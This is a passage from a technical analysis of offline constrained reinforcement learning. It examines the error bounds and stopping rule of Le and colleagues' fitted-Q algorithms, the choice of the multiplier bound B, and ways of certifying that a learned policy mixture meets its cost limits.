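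Approximate best responses are enough if the error is small. If every π_t comes within ε of the smallest estimated Lagrangian, the third step of the proof adds ε, and the gap is at most Regret_T/T + ε. The algorithm must then stop for any ω above ε. Related work states such allowances explicitly. *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues, 2019) analyses a similar game in which the learner can interact with the environment. It allows an error of ε₀ in the best response and ε₁ in the estimated costs, which together add ε₀ + 2ε₁ to the final error. Its algorithm also runs for a fixed number of rounds, so a poor best response worsens the answer but cannot stop the algorithm from finishing. *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (2025) defines its procedures as exact optimisers but notes that approximate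 ones suffice. In Algorithm 2, however, the user does not know ε, so they cannot tell whether a chosen ω is above it.

What happens without any assumption on FQI follows directly from the definitions, although Le and colleagues do not write it out. The upper value is the average of L̂(π_t, λ_t) plus Regret_T/T. The lower value comes from π̃_T, the policy that FQI learns at the average multipliers, and by linearity it is the average of L̂(π̃_T, λ_t). Therefore

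estimated gap = Regret_T/T + average over t of [L̂(π_t, λ_t) − L̂(π̃_T, λ_t)].

The theorem controls only the regret term. The other term measures how much worse the policies in the mixture did, at their own multipliers, than π̃_T would have done. It is zero or negative when the best responses are exact, but with FQI it can also be positive, and it need not shrink as the rounds go on.

Either sign can cause trouble in the example, even if FQE is exact and η is small. The correct reply is A when the multiplier is below 1.2 and B when it is above. If FQI wrongly returns A at any multiplier below 3, the multiplier falls from 5 to about 3 and stays there, with one round of A for every four of B. The mixture approaches the best permitted one, which has a cost of 0.44. But the average multiplier approaches 3, where the lower value is only 0.35, so the gap settles near 0.09. With ω = 0.05, the algorithm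 would never stop, even though it had found the right mixture.

Now suppose FQI returns A only when the multiplier is below 0.5. The mixture again approaches a cost of 0.44, and the average multiplier approaches 0.5 from above, so FQI still returns B. This gives a lower value of 0.475 and an estimated gap of −0.035. The correct reply is A, with a Lagrangian of 0.30, so the true gap is 0.14. The safeguard suggested earlier, which also checks the stored policies, would find A and prevent the false pass.

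A weaker condition than exact best response would be enough for the loop to stop. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines a "relative best response" as a reply that comes within ε of a chosen comparison strategy, not necessarily the best one. It proves that the average play then falls short of that strategy by at most ε plus the regret per round. In Algorithm 2 the comparison strategy is π̃_T, so the loop stops if the earlier policies do nearly as well as π̃_T. This condition is easiest to meet when π̃_T is a bad policy, so stopping alone is not evidence that FQI has worked well.

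### The mixture and the last policy

The proof bounds the gap of the mixture because, by linearity, the average of the policies' values over the rounds equals the value of the mixture. It does not bound the cost or the violation of the last policy, π_T. In the example with exact values, every policy is either A or B. If the algorithm stops in a round where it chooses A, the last policy exceeds the limit by 0.2, however small ω is. Running the algorithm longer does not help, because it keeps returning to A.

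This problem also matters in practice. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that users normally deploy the last policy rather than the mixture, and they show a standard primal-dual method oscillating on a problem with only two actions.

A guarantee for the last policy requires a different algorithm. The best policy under constraints generally has to randomise its actions, but FQI returns policies that pick one action in each state. Recent methods therefore add a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its choices, and often a quadratic penalty on the multipliers to reduce their oscillation. With the bonus, the best reply changes smoothly as the multipliers change. In a one-step problem with two actions, A and B, and an entropy bonus of weight 0.01, the best reply would choose A 20 per cent of the time at a multiplier of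 about 1.26, so a single policy could settle on the right mix of the two actions.

If the values are known exactly, such methods can converge almost as fast as the mixture guarantee, which needs a number of rounds that grows as 1/ω². Lu and colleagues' method reaches an error of order ε after roughly 1/ε² policy updates if it nearly solves the entropy-regularised problem before each change in the multipliers. With a single policy update per change, it needs roughly 1/ε^3.5 updates from a well-chosen starting policy and 1/ε⁵ otherwise. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) proves that another method's error shrinks by a constant factor per iteration, but Lu and colleagues note that the result covers one constraint and that its rate depends on constants that may be unbounded.

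Errors in the estimated action values limit this convergence. In the result that Lu and colleagues use for their policy updates, an error of e in these values contributes a term of 2e/(1 − γ)² at their step size, which is 800e when γ = 0.95. A learner that can collect new data can keep reducing e. Tran, Huynh and colleagues study that case in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026). They reduce the number of episodes needed from order 1/ε¹⁴, under the analysis in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024), to order 1/ε⁶, and extend the guarantee to problems with too many states to list.

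Their method cannot simply run on a fixed log. It is designed to assign optimistic values to actions with little data, which encourages the policy to try them, and every round adds at least one new run of the current policy to the data. The new data can correct an optimistic value that is wrong, whereas with a fixed log the error would remain in every later round.

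## How large the error of fitted Q evaluation can be

The convergence theorem bounds only the estimated gap. To learn anything about the true gap, a user also needs to know how far Ĉ(π) can be from C(π) and Ĝ(π) from G(π).

Theorem 4.2 of Le and colleagues bounds the error of FQE for a single policy π. The proof first bounds the error of one regression, then follows that error through the K passes, and finally converts an average over the log into an average over the states that π visits. The argument is the same for every cost, so this section gives it only for the main cost.

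### The error of one regression

The targets to which FQE fits Q_k in pass k are random because the next states are. Given the logged state and action, the average target is (T^π Q_{k−1})(x_i, a_i), so a perfect regression would return T^π Q_{k−1}. The regression error of the pass is the difference

e_k = T^π Q_{k−1} − Q_k.

Le and colleagues measure the size of e_k by ‖e_k‖_μ, its root mean square over μ, the distribution of states and actions in the log.

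Least squares picks the function in F that best fits the n records, but a function can fit them well by chance, and this is more likely if F is rich. The proof uses the pseudo-dimension, dim_F, to measure richness. Suppose we choose a threshold for each of several state-action pairs. Each function in F then produces a pattern, determined by which thresholds it exceeds. The pseudo-dimension is the largest number of pairs for which some choice of thresholds lets the functions in F produce every possible pattern. Weighted sums of d independent features have pseudo-dimension d. For a table with a separate entry for every state and action, the pseudo-dimension is the number of entries. For a neural network with piecewise linear units, W weights and L layers, it is at most of order WL log W.

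The simplest version of the proof also requires T^π Q_{k−1} to lie in F in every pass. Bellman completeness guarantees this by requiring T^π f to be in F for every f in F. This is much stronger than realizability, which only requires F to contain Q^π, because the early passes involve functions that may be very different from Q^π.

Under completeness, with probability at least 1 − δ, all K regression errors are below ε if

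n ≥ (24 · 214 · V⁴/ε²) · [ log(K/δ) + dim_F · log(320V²/ε²) + log(14e(dim_F + 1)) ].

Here V is the largest possible discounted cost of a run and e is about 2.718. The proof compares the fitted function Q_k with the ideal one, T^π Q_{k−1}. A standard result from regression theory bounds Q_k's excess squared error on new data by twice its excess on the records plus a remainder. Q_k fits the records at least as well as any other function in F, and T^π Q_{k−1} is in F by completeness, so the excess on the records is zero or negative. The remainder shrinks roughly as 1/n, so the root mean square error shrinks roughly as 1/√n, which is why the formula contains 1/ε². Le and colleagues point out that earlier analyses of related algorithms needed on the order of 1/ε⁴ records.

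If F is not complete, T^π Q_{k−1} may lie outside it. The inherent Bellman error d measures how far outside it can be in the worst case:

d = max over g in F of ( min over f in F of ‖f − T^π g‖_μ ).

We can then compare Q_k only with the function in F nearest to T^π Q_{k−1}, which raises the bound on each regression error from ε to 2d + ε. More data reduces ε but not d.

Le and colleagues concede that d cannot be estimated from data in general, but they expect a sufficiently expressive F to make it small. This is true of a class that can represent every function, but d need not fall steadily as F grows toward such a class. Van der Laan and Kallus (2025) point out in *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* that enlarging F can make completeness worse, because F must then also represent the Bellman images of the added functions. For example, a class that contains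 only Q^π is complete, since T^π leaves Q^π unchanged. If we add another function f, the class is no longer complete unless T^π f is f or Q^π. A user who switches to a larger network therefore cannot assume that d has fallen.

The definition of d above differs from the printed one for FQE, in which Le and colleagues weight the errors by the states and actions that π visits, because their proof requires weighting by those in the log. The difference matters when d is not zero. Suppose half the log comes from a part of the track that π never enters, and F represents the Bellman images badly there. The printed d could be zero, even though fitting those records would also distort the estimates on the part that π visits. The theorem is correct with the log's weighting, which Le and colleagues use in their definition for FQI.

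### How the errors add up over the passes

Because T^π leaves Q^π unchanged, the error after pass k is

Q^π − Q_k = T^π Q^π − T^π Q_{k−1} + e_k = γP^π(Q^π − Q_{k−1}) + e_k,

where P^π averages a function over the next state, with π choosing the action there. Each pass shrinks the old error by γ, moves it one step back in time and adds a new regression error. Over K passes this gives

Q^π − Q_K = e_K + γP^π e_{K−1} + γ²(P^π)² e_{K−2} + … + γ^K (P^π)^K (Q^π − Q₀).

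Averaging both sides over the starting states, with π choosing the first action, gives the error in Ĉ(π). The last pass contributes its regression error at the starting states. The pass before it contributes its error at the states π reaches after one step, multiplied by γ, and so on. If no regression were off by more than ε at any state, these errors would add up to at most ε/(1 − γ), which is 10ε at γ = 0.9. The arbitrary starting function Q₀ adds a remainder that shrinks as γ^K.

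### From the log's states to the policy's states

The regression bound limits only the average error over the log, so the error can still be large in the few records that resemble what π does. The concentrability coefficient bounds how much larger the error can be under π than over the log. Let β(m) be the largest factor by which any state-action pair can be more likely m steps into a run than in the log, whatever policies choose the actions. If a policy enters a bend at speed in 8 per cent of runs at step m, and such entries make up 2 per cent of the log, then β(m) is at least 4. The mean square of a regression error over the states at step m is at most β(m) times its mean square over the log, so the root mean square grows by at most a factor of √β(m).

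Le and colleagues combine these factors into one number:

β = (1 − γ)² · [ β(1) + 2γβ(2) + 3γ²β(3) + … ].

The weights add up to 1, so β is a weighted average of the β(m). β is at most LM if no state is ever more than L times as likely as it is in the log and the logging policy takes every action in every state with probability above 1/M. In the car-racing task, if the logging policy took each of the twelve actions more than 5 per cent of the time, M would be 20. The choice of actions alone could then multiply the error by √20, or about 4.5.

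If a policy can reach a state-action pair that never occurs in the log, β is infinite. Le and colleagues remark that β is finite in any problem with finitely many states and actions, but this is true only if the log covers every reachable pair. Even a finite β can be very large. In the "combination lock" problem, one action moves the agent a step forward along a chain and the other returns it to the start. A logging policy that picks between them at random takes twenty forward steps in a row about once in a million attempts, while a policy that always moves forward does so every time.

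*Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Jiang, 2019) shows that some limit on the coefficient is necessary for learning a good policy from a reasonable amount of data. It left open whether completeness is necessary too. The usual definition of the coefficient is still stricter than it needs to be, because it covers every policy. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) observes that a policy nobody would want to use can make the coefficient exponentially large even if the log covers all the good policies well. FQI needs broad coverage because its policy changes from pass to pass, but FQE evaluates one fixed policy π, so its proof can use the smaller ratios for the states and actions that π reaches.

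### The full bound and what it amounts to

Putting the three steps together gives Theorem 4.2. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|C(π) − Ĉ(π)| ≤ γ^{1/2}/(1 − γ)^{3/2} · [ √β · (2d + ε) + 2γ^{K/2} V/(1 − γ)^{1/2} ].

The required number of records is the one given above, with slightly larger constants if F is not complete.

The factor in front grows quickly as γ approaches 1. The table shows what is required to estimate the cost to within 0.01 if β = 4, V = 1, F is complete and K is large enough for the last term to vanish. The final column gives 24 · 214/ε² without the bracket that multiplies it.

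| γ | Factor in front | Regression error ε needed | Records, before the bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30 | 0.00017 | 1.8 × 10¹¹ |
| 0.95 | 87 | 0.000057 | 1.6 × 10¹² |
| 0.99 | 995 | 0.000005 | 2.0 × 10¹⁴ |

The bracket is also large. With a pseudo-dimension of 10, K = 231 and δ = 0.05, it is about 246 at γ = 0.9, which raises the requirement to about 4.5 × 10¹³ records. The car-racing log has about 94,000. With the same pseudo-dimension, the formula requires about 370,000 records to guarantee a regression error below 1, although the error can't exceed 1 anyway when all values are between 0 and 1.

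These numbers are evidence that the bound is loose, not that FQE needs so much data. In Le and colleagues' grid world, FQE's estimates came close to the true value with a log of 5,000 runs. A user can't use the bound as a margin of error in the stopping rule, but it shows what the error depends on.

Some of the looseness is easy to remove. To reach the factor of 30, the proof replaces an average of the β(m) with the more heavily weighted β, which introduces an extra factor of √(γ/(1 − γ)). The printed step also drops β(0), the ratio for the starting states, so it can fail if the log covers those states badly. Keeping the first average, (1 − γ)·[β(0) + γβ(1) + γ²β(2) + …], gives a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. This cuts the required number of records about tenfold in the example and about a hundredfold at γ = 0.99.

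We can also avoid the dependence on V⁴ by dividing all costs by V before running FQE and multiplying the estimate by V afterwards. The requirement then grows only with V². When a single step can cost 1 and γ = 0.99, V is 100, so this reduces the requirement by a factor of 10,000. The theorem also overstates the number of passes. At γ = 0.9 and V = 1, it requires 231 passes to bring the contribution of Q₀ below 0.001. The expansion over K passes shows that this contribution is at most γ^K, so 66 passes are enough.

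Nothing comparable helps with the inherent Bellman error, d. At γ = 0.9 and β = 4 the theorem multiplies d by 120, so a d of only 0.001 allows an error of 0.12 in the estimated cost, however large the log is. That is more than the cost limit of 0.1 in Le and colleagues' grid world. Even with the smaller factor of 1/(1 − γ), the allowed error would be 0.04.

### Using the same records in every pass

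The first step of the proof has a gap. The regression result applies to independent records whose targets come from a function chosen in advance, so Le and colleagues write "Consider Q_{k−1} fixed". But from the second pass on, the algorithm has fitted Q_{k−1} to the same records it now uses. If a few unusual next states pushed Q_{k−1} up or down, they also enter the new targets, so the errors in those targets no longer average out to zero as the result assumes.

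One remedy is to split the log into K parts and use a fresh part in each pass. This makes the argument valid as it stands, but it multiplies the required number of records by K. Another remedy needs fewer records. It uses the whole log in every pass and requires the regression bound to hold for every possible previous function in F at once. If F has N functions, this adds log N to the bracket, which already contains a term of about that size for the choice of Q_k. If F is infinite, N is replaced by the size of a finite set of functions that comes close to every member of F. The second remedy therefore changes the constants but usually not the 1/√n rate.

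Later analyses avoid the gap in other ways. *Minimax-Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation with Linear Function Approximation* (Duan and Wang, 2020) separates the error for linear functions into a leading part and a smaller remainder. The leading part contains the true Q function instead of a fitted one. Each record contributes the difference between the true value of the logged state and action and the observed reward plus the true value of the next state. These differences have mean zero given everything earlier in the log, so they cancel as independent errors would. The fitted functions affect only the remainder, which shrinks as 1/n.

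In *A Complete Characterization of Linear Estimators for Offline Policy Evaluation*, Perdomo, Bartlett and colleagues (2022) write the result of all the passes as a single formula. It contains only a few averages over the log, so they just need to show that those averages are close to their true values, and no step treats an earlier fit as fixed. Van der Laan and Kallus allow nonlinear functions, and their bound on each pass holds for the function that the algorithm actually fitted in the previous pass.

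The regression result also requires independent records, but the log consists of whole runs, in which each record depends on the one before. Duan and Wang require only that the runs are independent of each other. Van der Laan and Kallus assume independent transitions but note that the argument extends to runs whose dependence on the past fades quickly enough.

### Sharper bounds for linear functions

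Linear functions are weighted sums of d fixed features, and for them Duan and Wang replace β with a much smaller quantity. They still assume completeness. For discounted costs they analyse the function that repeated regression settles on, if it settles, rather than the result after K passes. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the leading part of their error is of order

1/(1 − γ)² · √( (1 + χ²_F)/n ),

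where 1 + χ²_F is the largest value, over all f in F, of the squared average of f under π divided by the average of f² in the log. The average under π discounts later steps.

χ²_F improves on concentrability because it counts only the differences between π and the log that affect the average of some function in F. If π spends most of its time in states that are rare in the log, but every function in F takes the same value in those states as in common ones, then the common records are sufficient and χ²_F can be small even though β is huge. If no state-action pair is more than 4 times as likely under π as in the log, then 1 + χ²_F is at most 4, and it may be much less. When the functions are linear, a user can also estimate χ²_F from the log, because it depends only on averages of the features.

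χ²_F can also be large because the features blur a distinction that matters. In Duan and Wang's example, the policy under evaluation stays forever in a state with reward 1, and another state has reward 0. The features of each logged action blend the two states in proportions z and 1 − z. At z = 0.75, 1 + χ²_F is 5. At z = 0.55 it is 101, and as z approaches 0.5 it grows without limit, because the log can no longer tell the two states apart.

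With ten features, as in the first row of the table, the leading term falls to 0.01 at about 11 million records. The remainder also has large constants, so the full bound needs about 180 million records even with the most favourable values for the other quantities in the theorem. This is still about 250,000 times fewer than Theorem 4.2 requires for the same pseudo-dimension. Duan and Wang also prove a nearly matching lower bound. Under mild conditions and with enough data, any estimator has an error of the same order, with probability at least 1/6, on some problem close to the given one. When completeness holds, a better estimator could therefore improve little more than the constants in linear FQE's error.

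Perdomo and colleagues ask when linear FQE, which they call fitted Q-iteration, works without completeness. They assume only that Q^π is linear in the features. Let φ be the feature vector of a logged state and action, and φ′ that of the next state with π's action. Each pass multiplies the error in the fitted weights by the matrix

A = γ · (average of φφᵀ)⁻¹ · (average of φφ′ᵀ),

and adds new sampling error. If all eigenvalues of A are smaller than 1 in size, a condition they call stability, old errors die out and the final error shrinks as √(d/n). If an eigenvalue is larger than 1, the variance grows exponentially with the number of passes.

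Their two-state example shows that stability depends on the log as well as the features. The first state always leads to the second, which leads back to itself, and the average cost is zero everywhere. The single feature equals 1 in the first state and 2 in the second. Q^π is zero, so the feature can represent it, but the class is not complete. Here A is a number. With γ = 0.9, it is 0.92 if 10 per cent of the records start in the first state, and the estimate converges. If 90 per cent do, A is 1.52 and the estimate diverges.

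Perdomo and colleagues show that completeness implies stability. A small enough shift between the log and the next step also implies stability, even without completeness. The shift is small enough if the mean square of every linear function at the next state and action is less than 1/γ² times its mean square in the log. That allows an increase of about 23 per cent at γ = 0.9 and only 2 per cent at γ = 0.99, whereas the ratio of 4 in the earlier numbers is an increase of 300 per cent. Stability can also hold when both conditions fail, so a user who finds that F is incomplete cannot conclude that FQE will diverge.

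Their error bound also need not grow as γ approaches 1. In another example, a state with a reward repeats with probability 0.7 and otherwise leads to a state with no further rewards. Errors fade after a few steps whatever γ is, and the term that measures their build-up stays below 2, while 1/(1 − γ) grows without limit. Bounds that depend only on γ can therefore badly overstate the error in problems where runs end early.

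### Reweighting the regressions

Van der Laan and Kallus remove the need for completeness by changing the regression instead of the function class. They attribute the problem to a mismatch between two ways of measuring error. Least squares keeps the average error over the log small. The Bellman operator shrinks the maximum error, and also the average error when states are weighted by how often π visits them, but it may increase the average error over the log. A pass that applies both can therefore increase the error.

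Their remedy is to weight each record by w, the ratio of how often π visits its state and action to how often they occur in the log. The visits are discounted, and the runs start from the logged states. With discount γ, a share of 1 − γ of the visits are starts, and the rest come one step after another visit. A state is therefore at most 1/γ times as common one step after a visit as it is among all visits. Moving one step ahead multiplies the root mean square error by at most 1/√γ. The Bellman operator also multiplies the error by γ, so the combined factor is at most √γ. If F is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members, the weighted regression cannot enlarge the difference between two functions. Each pass therefore multiplies the error by at most √γ, which is about 0.95 at γ = 0.9.

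With exact weights and unlimited data, the final error is at most 1/(1 − √γ) times the distance from Q^π to the nearest function in F. This factor is 19.5 at γ = 0.9 and about 200 at γ = 0.99. The bound no longer includes the inherent Bellman error, so F doesn't have to represent the image of every function it contains.

In practice the weights are estimates too. In the finite-data bound, their error appears only in a term that also contains the distance between T^π Q and its nearest function in F. This term vanishes if the weights are exact or F is complete, so a user with nearly correct weights and a nearly complete class benefits from both. Ordinary FQE in effect sets every weight to 1, so its weight error is the mismatch between the log and π, which more records do not reduce. In a small test on a version of the CartPole balancing task, estimated weights reduced the average error by only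 14 per cent.

The bound still requires coverage, because w must have an upper limit. The convexity condition also excludes ordinary neural networks of a fixed size, such as those in the car-racing experiment. Minimax methods avoid assuming completeness in another way. They search for a function whose Bellman errors a second class of functions cannot detect, but they typically need that second class to be rich enough to detect any error.

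In Algorithm 2, every policy from FQI picks a single action in each state, so the correct weight is zero for every record in which the logged driver took a different action. If the driver chose uniformly among the twelve actions, only about one record in twelve would have a nonzero weight. Van der Laan and Kallus' guarantee for the whole procedure, including their method of estimating the weights, requires w to stay above some positive number throughout the log. It therefore does not cover these policies unless the log contains only the actions they would have taken.

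## What a small estimated gap guarantees about true cost and violation

When the loop stops, the estimated gap is at most ω, but the true gap can differ for two reasons. FQE may misestimate the costs of the policies in the test, and FQI may return a policy π̃ that is not the best response to the average multipliers λ̄. Let e be a bound on the FQE error in every cost that enters the test, for both the mixture π̄ and π̃. Let f be a bound on how far the true Lagrangian of π̃ at λ̄ lies above its minimum over all policies. Theorem 4.2 gives e when its conditions on the log and the function class hold. Theorem 4.3 of Le and colleagues gives f under similar conditions, but with a factor of 2γ/(1 − γ)³, which is 1,800 at γ = 0.9, compared with 30 for FQE.

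### From the test to the true gap

The Lagrangian counts the main cost once and multiplies the constraint costs by weights that add up to at most B. If every cost is off by at most e, the Lagrangian is off by at most (1 + B)e. With U for the estimated upper value and ℓ for the estimated lower value, this means that

true upper value ≤ U + (1 + B)e,

true lower value ≥ ℓ − (1 + B)e − f.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

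true gap ≤ estimated gap + 2(1 + B)e + f.

This inequality follows directly from the test, though Le and colleagues do not state it. The true gap exceeds the estimated one when FQE underestimates the mixture's costs or overestimates those of π̃. Errors in the opposite directions make the estimated gap too large, which only makes the algorithm run longer than necessary.

The bound on the main cost follows from the same quantities. U is Ĉ(π̄) plus a penalty that is never negative, and the test ensures that U is at most ℓ + ω. Therefore

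C(π̄) ≤ Ĉ(π̄) + e ≤ U + e ≤ ℓ + ω + e.

The lower value ℓ is at most (1 + B)e above the true Lagrangian of π̃, which is at most f above that of the best permitted policy π*. The Lagrangian of π* is at most C(π*), because π* meets every limit. Together these steps give

C(π̄) ≤ C(π*) + ω + f + (2 + B)e.

Le and colleagues prove an inequality of the same form, but they assume that the multiplier player's regret per round is at most ω. The algorithm instead checks the estimated gap, which can be below ω while the regret per round is still above it. Starting the proof from this check avoids the problem and requires less of FQI. Their proof needs an accurate FQI policy in every round, whereas f concerns only the run that produced π̃. The policies in the mixture could come from a poor learner, as long as FQE evaluates them accurately.

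For the constraints, let v̂ be the mixture's largest estimated violation. If it is positive, U equals Ĉ(π̄) + B·v̂. The steps above also show that U is at most C(π*) + ω + f + (1 + B)e, so

v̂ ≤ (C(π*) − Ĉ(π̄) + ω + f + (1 + B)e)/B.

If main costs and their estimates lie between 0 and C̄, then C(π*) − Ĉ(π̄) is at most C̄. The true violation can exceed the estimated one by e, which gives

violation ≤ (C̄ + ω + f + (1 + B)e)/B + e.

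Only the width of the cost range matters, so the bound also covers the grid world, where the main cost lies between −1 and 0.

### The bounds in Theorem 4.4

Le and colleagues state their guarantee as Theorem 4.4. It assumes completeness and uses V̄ = C̄ + BḠ as a bound on the combined cost. With probability at least 1 − δ, the returned mixture satisfies

C(π̄) ≤ C(π*) + ω + (4 + B)γ/(1 − γ)³ · [ √β ε + 2γ^{K/2} V̄ ],

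G(π̄) ≤ τ + 2(V̄ + ω)/B + γ^{1/2}/(1 − γ)^{3/2} · [ √β ε + 2γ^{K/2} V̄/(1 − γ)^{1/2} ].

The dataset must contain at least as many records as Theorem 4.2 requires for FQE, with V̄ in place of V and K(m + 1)/δ in place of K/δ.

The first line is the cost bound derived above with the formulas for e and f filled in. To merge the two errors into one term, Le and colleagues replace FQE's factor with the larger γ/(1 − γ)³. At γ = 0.9 and B = 10, this raises the multiplier on √β ε from 1,800 + 12 × 30 = 2,160 to 14 × 900 = 12,600.

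The second line has a more serious problem. Since V̄ contains BḠ, the term 2(V̄ + ω)/B equals 2Ḡ + 2(C̄ + ω)/B, which never falls below 2Ḡ. In the grid world, Ḡ is 1 and the constraint cost is a probability, so a bound above 2 on the violation excludes nothing. Le and colleagues conclude that a large enough B makes the mixture approximately satisfy each constraint, but this doesn't follow from the theorem as printed in either the technical report or the conference version.

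It does follow from Lemma C.2 in the technical report's appendix, which the theorem's proof uses. The lemma bounds the largest estimated violation by 2(C̄ + ω)/B, which shrinks as B grows. In the final step, Le and colleagues replace C̄ with the larger V̄, which is valid but removes the benefit of a large B. The table compares the bounds for C̄ = Ḡ = 1, B = 30 and ω = 0.1, without estimation error.

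| Bound on the violation | Where it comes from | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 2(C̄ + BḠ + ω)/B | Theorem 4.4 | 2.07 |
| 2(C̄ + ω)/B | Lemma C.2 | 0.073 |
| (C̄ + ω)/B | Derived above, with e = f = 0 | 0.037 |

The lemma's bound is twice as large as necessary because its proof lets two main costs differ by 2C̄ and applies the stopping condition twice. The lemma also assumes that some policy meets the limits according to FQE's estimates, and that the lower value in the test is the smallest estimated Lagrangian of any policy. The derivation above needs neither assumption, and FQI does not ensure the second.

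### Choosing B

The violation bound derived above can also be written as (C̄ + ω + f + e)/B + 2e. Raising B lowers this bound, though never below 2e, but it also weakens the cost guarantee because the cost bound contains Be. The table shows both bounds for one limit with C̄ = Ḡ = 1, ω = 0.1, e = 0.01 and f = 0.05. The numbers of rounds come from the improved count for Theorem 4.1. The last column shows how the requirement in Theorem 4.4 grows with V̄⁴ when ε is fixed, ignoring logarithms.

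| B | Cost above the optimum, at most | Violation, at most | Rounds | Records, relative to B = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.136 | 28,000 | 1 |
| 30 | 0.47 | 0.059 | 250,000 | 63 |
| 100 | 1.17 | 0.032 | 2.8 million | 7,100 |

At B = 100 the cost bound is useless, because no two policies can differ in cost by more than 1. The records column is pessimistic, since rescaling the costs, as for Theorem 4.2, replaces V̄⁴ with V̄² and lowers the last two entries to about 8 and 84. FQE runs on each cost separately, so its own requirement doesn't depend on B.

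Agarwal and colleagues recommend raising B in proportion to √n for most classes of classifier. If e shrinks as 1/√n, that rate wouldn't work here because Be would stay constant. Raising B in proportion to n^{1/4} would instead make both C̄/B and Be shrink as n^{−1/4}.

Classification avoids this conflict because Agarwal and colleagues loosen each fairness limit by its sampling error before the run. Le and colleagues don't do this, but the same change would help Algorithm 2. Suppose the algorithm uses τ + e in place of τ. FQE may still put the constraint costs of π̃ too high by e, but the looser limit cancels that error, so ℓ is at most C(π*) + f + e. The cost bound becomes

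C(π̄) ≤ C(π*) + ω + f + 2e,

and at B = 30 the allowed excess falls from 0.47 to 0.17. The bound on the violation stays the same. The mixture may exceed the looser limit by (C̄ + ω + f + e)/B according to the estimates, and the loosening and the FQE error each add e. This is the 2e that the original bound already contained. However, the user has to know e, and the typical violation will probably rise even though the guarantee doesn't change. FQI's error f may also still grow with the multipliers, because they scale the combined cost.

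Even with the original limits, the cost bound is often tighter than the table shows. The FQE error in ℓ depends on the multipliers the algorithm used, so after the run we can replace B in the cost bound with the sum of the average multipliers. If that sum is 1, the FQE term is 3e, whatever B is. But if FQE makes every policy appear to break a limit, the multipliers rise towards B and this improvement disappears.

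B also does not have to be as large as the C̄/B term suggests. Let Λ be the sum of the optimal multipliers. By strong duality, a mixture that breaks the limits by at most v can cost at most Λv less than the best permitted policy. The upper value charges B times the worst violation, so

violation ≤ true gap/(B − Λ) if B > Λ.

*A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (Hong and Tewari, 2024) uses this kind of bound to show that a finite B is enough. Le and colleagues write that solving the problem exactly requires B = ∞, but under Slater's condition any B above Λ suffices. In the example with policies A and B, Λ is 1.2, so a true gap of 0.15 with B = 10 limits the violation to at most 0.15/8.8 = 0.017. The simpler bound with C̄ = 1 gives 0.115, and the true violation is 0.0125.

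Using this bound requires an upper limit on Λ, which Slater's condition provides. Hong, Li and Tewari (2023), in *A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, assume that some policy stays φ/(1 − γ) below every limit and that the user knows φ. With rewards of at most 1 per step, Λ is then at most 1/φ. If φ is 0.1, B = 20 limits the violation to a tenth of the true gap.

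If the guarantee allows a violation of κ, a user who cannot accept any violation can run the algorithm with the stricter limit τ − κ, which ensures that the mixture meets τ. Hong and colleagues show that, for their own algorithm, this satisfies the constraints exactly without changing the order of the number of records needed. The stricter limit raises the cost only modestly if some policy is far enough below the original limits. Suppose a policy with cost C₀ stays s below every limit. Mixing it into π* with weight κ/s meets the stricter limits and raises the cost by κ(C₀ − C(π*))/s. In the example, the increase is 1.2κ, but policy B is only 0.05 below the limit, so κ has to be smaller than 0.05. With C̄ = 1, ω = 0.1 and no estimation error, the simpler bound gives κ = 1.1/B, where B is the bound on the multipliers, so that bound would have to exceed 22.

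### Certifying safety without the gap

After the run, a more direct way to check safety is available. FQE has estimated the mixture's constraint cost, and the true cost is at most e higher:

G(π̄) ≤ Ĝ(π̄) + e.

If Ĝ(π̄) is at most τ − e, the mixture meets its limit. This holds however the user found the mixture, and it doesn't depend on B, ω or FQI. Le and colleagues also describe FQE as what ultimately certifies that the constraints are satisfied. Bounding the true violation directly from Ĝ(π̄) never gives a weaker result than bounding it through the gap, because the gap gives only an upper bound on the estimated violation, which the user can calculate exactly from Ĝ(π̄).

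The gap still has two other uses. Before the run, the user can use it to choose values of B and ω that will keep the violation of any returned mixture small. After the run, it bounds how far the mixture is from optimal. Evaluating the mixture alone cannot provide this bound, because optimality depends on what other policies could achieve.

The earlier mixture, which plays A a quarter of the time, shows how much the two certificates can differ. Suppose B = 10 and the average multiplier is 1. Suppose also that FQE estimates A's constraint cost as 0.26 when it is 0.30, estimates every other cost correctly, and FQI correctly returns A as π̃.

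| | True value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint cost of the mixture | 0.1125 | 0.1025 |
| Violation | 0.0125 | 0.0025 |
| Upper value | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Lower value | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Gap | 0.15 | 0.09 |

With ω = 0.1, the algorithm stops even though the true gap is 0.15. The worst-case correction is 2 × 11 × 0.04 = 0.88, so the inequality only guarantees that the true gap is at most 0.97. The actual difference between the estimated and true gaps is 0.06.

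The correction is so large because it assumes that every cost is off by 0.04 in the harmful direction. Here the main costs are exact and the constraint-cost error affects only a quarter of the mixture, so it lowers the upper value by 10 × 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.10 instead of 0.44. It also lowers the lower value by 0.04, because π̃ is the same policy A, and this offsets part of the effect on the gap. If FQE had overestimated A's constraint cost by the same amount, the estimated gap would have been 0.21 and the algorithm would have continued.

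The upper bound on the mixture's cost is 0.44 + 0.1 + 12 × 0.04 = 1.02, which is useless if no cost exceeds 1. Using the actual average multiplier lowers the bound to 0.66. The gap bounds the violation by (1 + 0.1 + 0.44)/10 + 0.04 = 0.194, while the direct check bounds it by 0.0025 + 0.04 = 0.0425. Neither bound proves that the mixture is safe, and it does in fact exceed its limit, but the direct check shows that the excess is less than half the limit.

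### Choosing and evaluating policies on the same log

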